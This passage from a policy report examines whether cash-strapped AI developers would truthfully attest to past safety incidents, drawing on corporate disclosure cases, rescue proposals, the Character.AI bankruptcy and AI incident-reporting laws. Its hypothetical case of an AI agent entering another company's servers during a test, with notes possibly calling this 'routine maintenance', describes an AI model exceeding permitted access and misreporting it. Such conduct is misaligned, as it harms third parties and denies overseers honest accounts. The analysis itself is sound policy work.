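Two of Rice and Weber's results seem to have opposite implications for a developer with six weeks of cash. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report a weakness, as the decision model in the previous section predicts. But companies in poor financial health were more likely to report one, whereas in the model, firms near failure lie at almost any detection rate. One possible explanation is the auditor, whom the model leaves out. An auditor expects lawsuits if a financially shaky client collapses, so it has good reason to look harder for weaknesses and insist that the client report them.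 Rice and Weber did find more reporting where auditors had put in more effort, and also where the auditor or the management had recently changed. If this explanation is right, the result gives little reason to expect a chief executive who signs alone to report problems.

Attestations also seem to be more reliable when an auditor is involved. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) compared companies that had claimed effective controls. Those where only management had attested later corrected their accounts 46% more often than those where an auditor had attested too. But the companies without an auditor's attestation were smaller, and small companies may make more mistakes anyway.

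Rice and Weber then asked, with their colleague Biyu Wu, whether the companies that kept quiet had faced consequences. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes their 2015 study of 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand. The other 525 had not, but 314 of them acknowledged when they issued the correction that they had had one. Of the companies that admitted to a weakness at either point, 30% had done so in time to warn anyone, which is close to the earlier figure.

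The researchers compared what happened to the two groups after the correction. They allowed for the size of the error, how long it had lasted and how the stock market had reacted to the news. The companies that had given a warning generally did worse:

| What happened after the correction | How much more likely if the company had reported a weakness beforehand |
|---|---|
| Enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | About 6% |
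| Class action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| Replacement of top management | 15 to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |

Companies that reported weak controls were more likely to be penalised than those that reported nothing, even when there was evidence of intentional misreporting. Regulators tend to bring the cases they expect to win, and a company that has reported weak controls will find it harder to claim later that it did not know its accounts might be wrong. Weber was only mildly surprised that companies went unpunished for staying silent, but had not expected companies to be penalised after disclosing problems.

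This is the reverse of Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, in which confessing always brings a lighter penalty than being caught. A developer's lawyers could easily reason the same way about the break-in. If the company reports it and a second incident follows, the report is evidence that the company knew its agents were dangerous.

The study includes only companies that ended up correcting their accounts. It leaves out any company that reported a weakness, fixed it and never had to correct anything, though reporting may have saved such a company a great deal of trouble. The study therefore shows only that reporting a weakness didn't protect companies whose accounts later proved wrong, not that reporting is a bad idea on the whole. Companies that report their weaknesses may also differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

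The reports are useful to investors when companies do make them. The American Accounting Association (2017) summarised a later study of 127 frauds, in which auditors had reported a material weakness beforehand in 36 cases but not in the other 91. Companies with reported weaknesses went on to disclose fraud 80 to 90% more often than companies in general.

### Cybersecurity certifications by defence contractors

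American defence contractors that handle sensitive information must put a long list of security controls in place and report a score, from −203 to 110, for how many they have. For years most contractors graded themselves. A contractor that bills the government while knowingly breaking these rules can be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. The law also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

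LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, gave itself a perfect cybersecurity score of 110 in October 2021, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*. Government assessors examined its systems in February 2024 and scored them at −170. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had knowingly failed to comply with cybersecurity requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. The settlement included no finding of liability, so it has not been established that anyone at LOGZONE knew the score was wrong.

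About 28 months passed between the perfect score and the assessment, and another 28 before the settlement. A developer about to run out of money would hardly care about a penalty that far off. In the model, a detected liar loses everything, but this company paid back only roughly three-quarters of the value of its two Navy contracts, which 256 Today's *DOJ's Huntsville cybersecurity settlement sends message to defense contractors* put at about $680,000.

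The LOGZONE case was unusual because no whistleblower started it. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* describes whistleblowers as increasingly driving enforcement, and notes that a contractor can be liable for a false certification even without a breach of its systems. In May 2025 a defence contractor and the company that had bought its cybersecurity business paid $8.4 million to settle a whistleblower's case, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The buyer was liable because it had taken over the business, so anyone considering rescuing a developer by acquiring it has good reason to review the engineers' memos before the purchase.

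Other settlements have been similar in size. Lollar, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, reported a December 2025 settlement of about $420,000 with Swiss Automation, a machining company that had allegedly failed to protect technical drawings. Honeywell settled for $2 million.

Formally, an honest low score did not automatically exclude a contractor. Cohen Seglias' *Contractor Settles False Claim Allegations Over Cybersecurity Violations* explains that LOGZONE's contracts required it to enter a score from a current assessment. The reporting rule set no minimum, so in this respect it resembled a disclosure condition. But the same contracts also required adequate security, so a contractor that reported −170 would have been admitting that it had broken another clause, and would probably have expected its customer to notice. A safety attestation would have the same defect if an agency promised to accept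 any honest report and another regulator then used it to withdraw the developer's product.

Settlements are a poor guide to how often contractors lie. They include only contractors that somebody investigated, and they leave out firms that the rules deterred from bidding for defence work.

### The Uber breach

Uber's case is the closest of these to the break-in at the start of this report. In 2014 a hacker found a digital key in Uber's code and used it to download information about tens of thousands of drivers. The breach prompted an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The FTC demanded in writing that Uber disclose any other unauthorised access to personal information. This duty was ongoing, but it did not require Uber to have had no other breaches.

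Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, testified to the FTC under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, hackers emailed to say they had stolen a large amount of Uber's user data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* reports trial evidence that the hackers had taken records on about 57 million users and 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and that Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin and had them sign non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data.

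The U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) includes the appeal court's account of how Uber relabelled the hack. The agreements recast the theft as "research" under Uber's bug bounty scheme, which paid outside researchers for finding and reporting security flaws. Sullivan also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, though the hack had just shown that some of it was not. His team knew that news of the breach would "play very badly" after what he had told the investigators.

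The false statements were therefore part of a longer effort to hide the breach, in which Uber first reclassified it and then defended the new label. Sullivan kept the breach from the lawyers dealing with the FTC, including the general counsel. If asked, the general counsel could have signed a statement in good faith that Uber had reported every breach it knew of.

Uber hired a new chief executive in 2017. Sullivan gave him a misleading account of the breach, but the new management investigated, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November. This fits Rice and Weber's finding that companies with new managers report more weaknesses. People who did not hide a problem have less to lose by revealing it. An investor who insists on replacing a distressed developer's chief executive might therefore reveal more problems than an attestation would.

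A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious crime and actively concealing it. The maximum sentences were five years for obstruction and three for misprision. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*, the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. He was also given 200 hours of community service. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) called it probably the first criminal case against a security executive for mishandling a breach. Executives would have had little reason to expect prosecution in 2016. They now know it can happen, but the only sentence so far involved no prison. The personal risk in the decision model was much harsher.

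Sullivan appealed, arguing in part that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether this would have been a defence, because Uber admittedly had such a duty and the judges saw no reasonable possibility that the jury had convicted him without also finding that he had caused Uber to break it. They also held that an agreement signed after the hack could not make the hackers' access lawful in retrospect. They affirmed the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

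Prosecutors agreed not to charge Uber itself, which admitted concealing the breach. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach* lists the new management's prompt investigation and disclosure among their reasons. Late disclosure still had substantial consequences for the company, which had also paid $148 million to settle with the states and accepted 20 years of privacy obligations to the FTC.

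Meanwhile the hackers had gone on to break into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to extort money from it. Sullivan knew they were attacking other companies. An early report might have helped the police stop them.

### Avoidance and false statements compared

| Case | What firms had to state | Who checked | Penalty for a false statement | What firms did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paycheck Protection Program | That they needed the loan | Almost nobody beforehand; the SBA reviewed some large loans later | Repayment, or prosecution for fraud | Most signed; some large firms gave the money back |
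| Main Street | Their eligibility, plus promises about pay and payouts | The lending bank, in part | Early repayment, or prosecution for fraud | Most stayed away, often because ordinary loans were better |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | That their financial controls worked | Management, and an auditor at larger firms | SEC action or lawsuits, but no likelier than after an honest report | About two-thirds of firms with a known later correction had missed or hidden a weakness |
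| Defence contractors | How many security controls they had | Mostly the contractors themselves | Up to triple damages; usually a settlement | An unknown number overstated their scores |
| Uber | Any other unauthorised access to personal data | FTC investigators, who relied on Uber's answers | Criminal charges for the executive | Concealed the breach for a year |

Firms stayed away or pulled out mainly when they could get money elsewhere, as Shake Shack could, and as could the healthy companies that took ordinary bank loans instead of Main Street loans. Unattractive terms and unwelcome publicity also put firms off. Vague wording seems to have troubled honest firms in particular, since applicants willing to invent a payroll were unlikely to worry about what "necessary" meant.

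False statements were more common when the facts were internal to the firm and no outsider checked them before the money was paid. The harm that would come from telling the truth also mattered. Uber's security chief had just testified, and a contractor reporting a score of −170 would have been admitting a breach of contract. All five cases had harsh penalties on paper, but these came late or only to those whom somebody exposed. Exposure came from a government assessor, a whistleblower, a new chief executive or a correction to the accounts. The attestations themselves revealed very little, although they made it easier to punish people afterwards.

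None of these cases isolates the effect of an attestation on a failing firm, because none involved a group of similar firms near collapse in which only some had to sign. Every PPP borrower had to certify its need. Companies attest to their controls every year, whether or not they are in trouble, and Uber was in no danger of running out of money that winter. Main Street borrowers had to certify that, after receiving the loan, they could pay their debts for the next 90 days and did not expect to file for bankruptcy, which excluded the most desperate firms by design. The Fed removed that programme's certification of need before anybody had borrowed. Removing it halfway through would have created a decent natural experiment.

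## Who has proposed rescuing AI developers, and on what conditions

The agency in the opening case is imaginary. The American debate has mostly been about whether the government should rescue AI developers at all. Those who have proposed conditions have given much more thought to who should own a failed developer than to what it should have to say about its past incidents.

### Four kinds of support

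A developer that is running out of time might need money, a new shareholder, chips to run its models, or access to a model it does not own. The speeds in this table are rough guesses for a supplier that has already decided to help.

| Support | Who could supply it | How quickly | Is the supplier a competitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or guarantees | Governments, banks, investors, chip and cloud companies | Days from a company; probably months from a government with no programme in place | Often, if it is a cloud company |
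| Public equity | Governments | Months | No, but it may also regulate the developer |
| Computing power | Cloud companies, public computing centres | Hours or days, if chips are idle | Often |
| Model access | Other AI developers | Minutes | Almost always |

Governments can act quickly when they have the legal procedures. Scherer recounts that US regulators took over Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023 and had agreed to guarantee all of its deposits by Sunday evening. No comparable procedure exists for a failing AI developer. The closest policy may be an executive order that encourages federal agencies to support data centres with loans, guarantees and grants. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists the order among the industry's subsidies. But its purpose is to get data centres built, so it would do little to help a developer pay next month's wages.

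Companies in the industry already guarantee each other's debts. Ramzanali describes an $8 billion data centre that two infrastructure companies are building for Anthropic, with finance from J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs. Google guarantees the financing. It also invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it would have several reasons to help Anthropic in a crisis, but the two companies' models compete, which would be a reason not to.

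Microsoft and Amazon also sell computing power while developing their own models. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave are less likely to be competitors, but Ramzanali expects some of them to go out of business in a crash, just when developers would need them. Public computing power is scarcer. A US pilot programme offers some to researchers, and Ramzanali mentions a proposal for companies to lease their spare capacity to government-owned systems. Either could in principle become an emergency reserve, though neither is intended as one now.

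Access to another developer's model is the easiest kind of support to start, and it is just as easy to withdraw. Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*. The VPA report proposes a law against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers in access, speed, cost and quality. Under that law, a provider that demanded a safety attestation only from a struggling rival would have to explain how the rival differed from its other customers. An unreported break-in at the rival might be a good enough explanation if the provider knew about it.

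The developer could also avoid the question by switching to a free model that it runs itself. Schneier and Sanders say in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that free models are only a few months behind those of the leading labs. Requiring an attestation is therefore more likely to drive developers away from model access than from cash, which has no free substitute.

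Attesting to a competitor is also riskier than attesting to a public agency. If the chief executive in the opening case disclosed the break-in to a cloud company with its own models, a rival's sales team might hear of it within a week. In the decision model, the harm to the developer from disclosure was 20 out of a possible 100. The harm would presumably be greater if the first person to read the disclosure were competing for the developer's customers.

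### The backstop and equity debates

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. According to Scherer, Friar cited AI's economic importance and the need to stay ahead of China, then backed away from the suggestion after a public outcry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not want the government to bail the company out if it failed. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, rejected a bailout, and Ramzanali writes that the White House disavowed Friar's remark.

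Friar had talked about the government guaranteeing finance for chips and data centres, which would make borrowing cheaper for a healthy company. That is different from rescuing a failing one, unless the borrower fails and the government has to pay its lenders. Some investors had evidently considered public money too. J.P. Morgan's analysts, whom Ramzanali cites, added up what various capital markets could contribute to some $5 trillion of AI infrastructure over five years, and labelled the $1.4 trillion shortfall as a need for "Alternative Capital/Government".

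A few weeks after the backstop episode, Sacks posted that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Scherer treats this as an early sign of a campaign for a bailout. Sacks did not ask for money, however, and the post could equally have been an argument against regulating the industry.

By 2026 the discussion had moved from guarantees to shares. Quartz reported that the Trump administration was in active talks about acquiring stakes in leading AI companies. Altman had first pitched the idea in 2025, as a plan for AI companies to donate shares to a public fund that would pay returns to citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a public fund to receive half the equity of the top AI companies, along with board seats and votes. The administration had already taken stakes in Intel, nine quantum computing firms and several rare earth miners. In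 mid-August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders still described public stakes in AI companies as a proposal.

Neither plan is a rescue, but Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that public ownership could lead to one. In Quartz's paraphrase, her concern is that once the government owns part of a developer, it has a powerful incentive to rescue the company if things go wrong and to go easy on safety regulation in the meantime. Warren had written to the White House in November 2025 to demand assurances that it would not bail out OpenAI or its competitors.

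Owning shares in a developer would give the government a financial reason to keep safety incidents quiet. Suppose it owns 10% of a developer worth $500 billion, and news of an incident would cut the share price by 4%. Making the incident public would cost the government $2 billion. In the decision model, the detection rate needed to keep developers honest doubled when the agency spared half of the liars it caught, and a government that owned shares could well be that lenient. It might also hesitate to withhold support from a developer that refused to sign.

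One advantage of government ownership is that a director appointed by the government could ask to see the engineers' memo instead of relying on a signed statement from the chief executive. Senator Sanders's plan would provide such directors. If the government held shares without votes or board seats, it would still have a conflict of interest but would have no director who could ask for internal documents.

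### What the rescue plans would demand

The most detailed plan for a failed developer is *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a law proposed by the think tank New Consensus. A council of regulators would decide in advance which technology companies were systemically important, for example because hospitals or banks depended on them and could not easily switch. When one of these companies was failing or likely to fail, a new agency would take control, keep its services running and turn it into a non-profit. A frontier AI developer would become a public research institute. Levies on the industry would cover the cost.

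Shareholders would lose everything, and the agency could claw back executives' bonuses and proceeds from stock sales from the previous five years. The plan sets the government's price at roughly the current liquidation value of the company's physical assets, plus the value of patents and software that have already earned revenue, minus its debts. It excludes goodwill. If a developer had chips that would sell for $1.5 billion today, revenue-earning software worth $0.5 billion and debts of $3 billion, the total would be minus $1 billion and the owners would get nothing, even if investors had valued the company at $50 billion in its last funding round.

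A developer could not avoid this regime by failing to apply, because the agency would decide when to intervene. But executives who stood to lose five years of bonuses would have a strong reason to hide how close the company was to failure. They might sell the company to a rival before the agency stepped in, or cut the staff who monitor its models to make the cash last another quarter.

Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI firms and argues that any relief the government did provide should bring the public a commensurate benefit, such as shares. He would prefer that public bodies buy data centres, which could be sold cheaply after a crash, and run them as a public cloud, taking care not to bid up the price. This largely avoids the problem of attestations, because a government buying data centres doesn't need to know whether the previous owner's AI agents ever broke into anything.

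Schneier and Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if the markets rejected them. They would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the part that runs them would become a regulated utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and staff who disliked civil service pay could leave. Letting them leave could do harm, because they may be the ones who know about problems such as a stray password. So far the plan has not been needed. Anthropic went public in November 2026 in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

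Scherer opposes any bailout, partly because the conditions attached to bailouts have often been weak. The 2008 rescue of the financial sector banned new golden parachutes for senior executives but let them collect those already in their contracts. The head of General Motors left with $20 million in March 2009, after the company had accepted more than $17 billion of public money and two months before it filed for bankruptcy. The insurer AIG paid more than $165 million in retention bonuses within months of its rescue. Negotiations during a crisis evidently produced weak limits on pay, and there is no obvious reason why they would produce stronger safety conditions.

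Scherer proposes Chapter 11 for a developer that is sound but short of cash. This part of US bankruptcy law protects a company from its creditors while it restructures its debts. It doesn't work for a large bank because it would freeze customers' deposits for months, but an AI developer holds no deposits. Some of Scherer's other arguments are out of date, such as the claim that generative AI tends to break down on moderately complex tasks, but the argument for Chapter 11 doesn't depend on them.

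New Consensus disagrees about bankruptcy because the court would sell a developer's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the highest bidder, who could be a foreign adversary, and intimate user data could go to advertisers. If the developer closed instead, the hospitals and agencies that used its models would lose them overnight.

Chapter 11 may also require public money. A company has to pay its staff and its cloud bills during the case, and few lenders want to finance that in a panic. Scherer notes that when General Motors and Chrysler went through Chapter 11 in 2009, the government lent them the money to keep operating, and the process took weeks, though it can take years. If an AI developer needed a similar loan, the government would again have to decide what conditions to attach.

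### Safety in the rescue plans

None of these conditions would require an officer to attest to anything about past incidents, so the page in the opening case remains hypothetical. The plans deal with safety mostly by changing who is in charge. New Consensus expects a non-profit institute to test its models properly because it would no longer be under pressure to ship products, and Schneier and Sanders expect something similar from democratic oversight. Both could be right about the future, but the other company's servers in the opening case would still be open.

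Two parts of the New Consensus plan do concern the past. One is a preservation order, which would forbid a failing developer to delete data or model weights and would override managers' attempts to destroy evidence of safety violations. It has an advantage over an attestation because nobody has to confess. The agency could find the engineers' memo if it still existed when the order arrived, but a developer that saw the order coming might delete the memo first.

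The other is the levy, under which developers with the most debt, the most dangerous models or the poorest safety records would pay the highest premiums into the rescue fund. But a safety record consists largely of known incidents. If each reported incident added $5 million a year to a developer's premium, hiding one would save the developer that much each year, even if it never needed rescuing. A clean-record condition gives developers the same kind of reason to hide incidents, but only if they think they may need support. Premiums could work better if they depended on outside tests of the models, because a developer can't improve its results by hiding incidents.

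Ramzanali wants the Department of Justice to seek prison sentences for any fraud behind an AI crash. The paper contrasts the more than 1,700 people sent to prison for financial fraud related to Covid-19 with the one American banker imprisoned over the 2008 crisis. The government seems to find it much easier to imprison people who invent a payroll than executives who misdescribe a complicated business. An AI developer's chief executive who signed a false safety attestation would probably be more like the bankers, and so harder to imprison.

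The closest real examples of such conditions are therefore the certifications that other rescue programmes have used, such as the Paycheck Protection Program's statement of need. The closest real process for an AI developer in distress is bankruptcy, in which a company must disclose a good deal about itself to a court, its creditors and possible buyers.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI runs a service on which people chat with AI characters. Its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The company had more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Families had also filed several lawsuits against it, saying that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy,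 citing legal and operational woes*.

Character.AI was in financial distress and also had a safety problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company's explanation to the court, in which it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The chief executive, Colin Adams, also filed a declaration about the company's finances. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported from the documents that the company was still burning through cash. Such a declaration is close to an attestation, because the signer states facts under penalty of perjury to get the court's protection. But the signer has to explain why the company cannot pay its bills, and may never mention a secret incident that has not yet cost the company money.

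The company got some private support, or something close to it, before it filed. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which reproduces a court notice, mentions a services agreement with Disney dated 18 September, 24 days before the filing. The services agreement included an "Exclusivity and Prepayment Agreement", which suggests that Disney paid for services in advance and got exclusive rights of some kind in return. Disney then offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology, which became the opening bid in a court-supervised auction.

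At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform, including the brand, apps and models, with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney got its licence for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part of the platform bid was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together the bids barely exceed the lower limit of the company's debts, before lawyers' fees and any damages to the families, so shareholders will probably get little or nothing. The court still has to approve both sales, at a hearing planned for 7 and 8 December.

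Scherer's view that an AI company can go through ordinary bankruptcy looks fairly sound so far. The service kept running and several buyers came forward. But 50 days passed between the filing and the auction, and the developer in the opening case has only enough cash for 42. Chapter 11 would help by letting it stop paying old debts, though it would still need to pay for chips every day.

The case also supports New Consensus's worry about user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the 48-page draft contract for buyers left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general filed an objection to the sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale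 included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included the risk scores the company had attached to users it had flagged. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, added that the only bidder then disclosed had existed for one day when the company picked it.

The company announced on 2 December that it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. It did not credit the states, but the timing suggests that their objection had some effect. The states could object only because the bankruptcy had made the sale public. A private sale to the same buyer might have closed before any regulator read the contract.

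The court process was much less effective at making safety information public. One of the states' complaints was that "Bidders know more than the court". According to the Illinois Attorney General, the company had told bidders about its safety failures and possible legal trouble. Bidders had good reason to ask, since they might soon own the product, but they had no reason to tell anyone else, and the winning bidder would have a reason not to. A lender that asks an AI developer about its incidents could likewise learn about them and have a financial reason to keep them secret.

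General Motors' bankruptcy in 2009 is a better test of whether a court would uncover a secret incident than Character.AI's, because Character.AI's alleged harms were already in the newspapers. In the bankruptcy, which the government financed, General Motors sold its main business to a new company, free of most old claims. In 2014 the new company began recalling millions of cars with faulty ignition switches, which some of its engineers had known about since before the bankruptcy. Neither the court nor the government, which had become the largest shareholder, had found out. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the sale order could not block the claims of owners who had received no notice of the defect. That ruling gives anyone who buys a bankrupt AI developer a financial reason to ask who its models may have harmed, and to make sure those people are notified before the sale.

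## What AI developers must report, and what they have reported

A lender that wanted to ask an AI developer about past incidents would probably copy the definition of an incident from a reporting law, because the developer has to apply that law anyway. The obvious sources are three American state laws and the European Union's AI Act. The opening case assumed a law that counted the break-in as a serious incident, but the state laws probably don't. If the loan papers used a state definition, the chief executive could truthfully sign either kind of attestation without mentioning the break-in.

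### The four reporting laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and requires them to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
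- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed types, such as a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

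The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, use nearly the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the act's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days.

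The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can comply. The code is voluntary, and Meta publicly declined to sign it in 2025, but the duty in the Act still applies to Meta. Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission (2025) has published draft guidance on that duty.

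| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
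| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
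| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Commission waited a year before enforcing its rules so that developers could get ready, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

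What starts the deadline affects whether a developer can delay reporting by staying deliberately ignorant. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a developer could postpone the deadline by not deciding what the memo means. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if nobody has reached a conclusion. If a developer never checks its logs, it learns nothing and none of these deadlines starts.

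Every frontier developer has to report, but in all three states only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined for failing to. A smaller developer with six weeks of cash left could ignore the requirement without risking a fine under any of these laws.

An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter. A California State Senate press release on that version gave major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model as examples of reportable incidents. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, later amendments limited some categories of incident to events that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

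### The Illinois audit

From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the section of the law on safety frameworks, which are the developer's published plans for managing catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in a different section.

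An auditor could still come across an unreported incident. The developer has to follow a framework that describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor who asked how this worked in practice might well find the engineers' memo, because the law gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

The drafters may have meant the audit to cover incident reports as well. The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to comply with a suitable federal law instead, but only if that law requires outside audits of "critical safety incident reporting" at least equivalent to those in Illinois. This condition makes little sense unless the drafters thought their own audit covered such reports.

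### One break-in under four laws

The agent in the opening case entered another company's servers during an internal test, but it didn't touch any model weights. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The case therefore doesn't fit any of the first three kinds of incident on California's list, at least on the most natural reading.

The fourth is less clear. If the agent's progress notes described the break-in as "routine maintenance", the company would have to decide whether this was deception or a careless label, whether it was meant to subvert monitoring, and whether it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because a general test of an agent's abilities isn't designed to bring out deception.

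The company must report only if the answer to all three questions is yes. If an honest lawyer thought each answer had a 70% chance of being yes, and the answers were independent, the chance of three yeses would be about 34%. A lawyer who wants to avoid reporting needs only one no, and can probably justify it without saying anything false.

If the servers had belonged to a hospital and a patient had come to harm, the event might have counted as the third kind of incident. But the company could argue that it never lost control of the agent, which only followed the test's instructions, though on the wrong network.

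The European rules are more likely to cover the break-in. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to the law firm BCLP. A break-in by the developer's own agent could count as such a breach even if nobody was hurt. If the servers held personal data, the company might also have to consider whether the break-in harmed fundamental rights.

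The company would still have to decide whether the breach was serious. Latham & Watkins say the code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents, and think this gives developers some leeway. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for incident reports (MLex, 2025). A template makes reports more consistent, but a developer uses it only after deciding to report.

The code does make it harder to avoid finding out about problems. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories must set up and staff a process for tracking and documenting relevant information throughout a model's life, including before its release. A signatory that had no usable logs of the agent's test would have broken that commitment even if nothing had gone wrong.

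An engineer who disagreed with the company's decision would have limited protection. California protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe the developer has broken this law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. If the break-in isn't a critical safety incident, the company broke no reporting duty by keeping quiet, so the engineer would have to argue that the break-in showed a catastrophic danger, or rely on more general whistleblower laws. The legislature also removed contractors from the new protections, although the people who run a developer's tests may well be contractors.

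All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A false safety attestation could violate these bans as well as fraud laws, but the extra penalty of up to $1 million would add little to the threat of prison.

### Developers with listed shares

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 brought it under US securities law. The SEC requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. But the SEC defines an incident as something that jeopardises the company's own systems or information. If a listed developer's agent broke into another listed company, the victim might be the only one required to report it.

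The general rules against misleading investors are probably more useful. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google disclosed the flaw only months later, when the Wall Street Journal was about to report it. In the meantime its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A listed developer would run a similar risk if it warned investors that its agents "could" enter outside systems when it knew that one already had.

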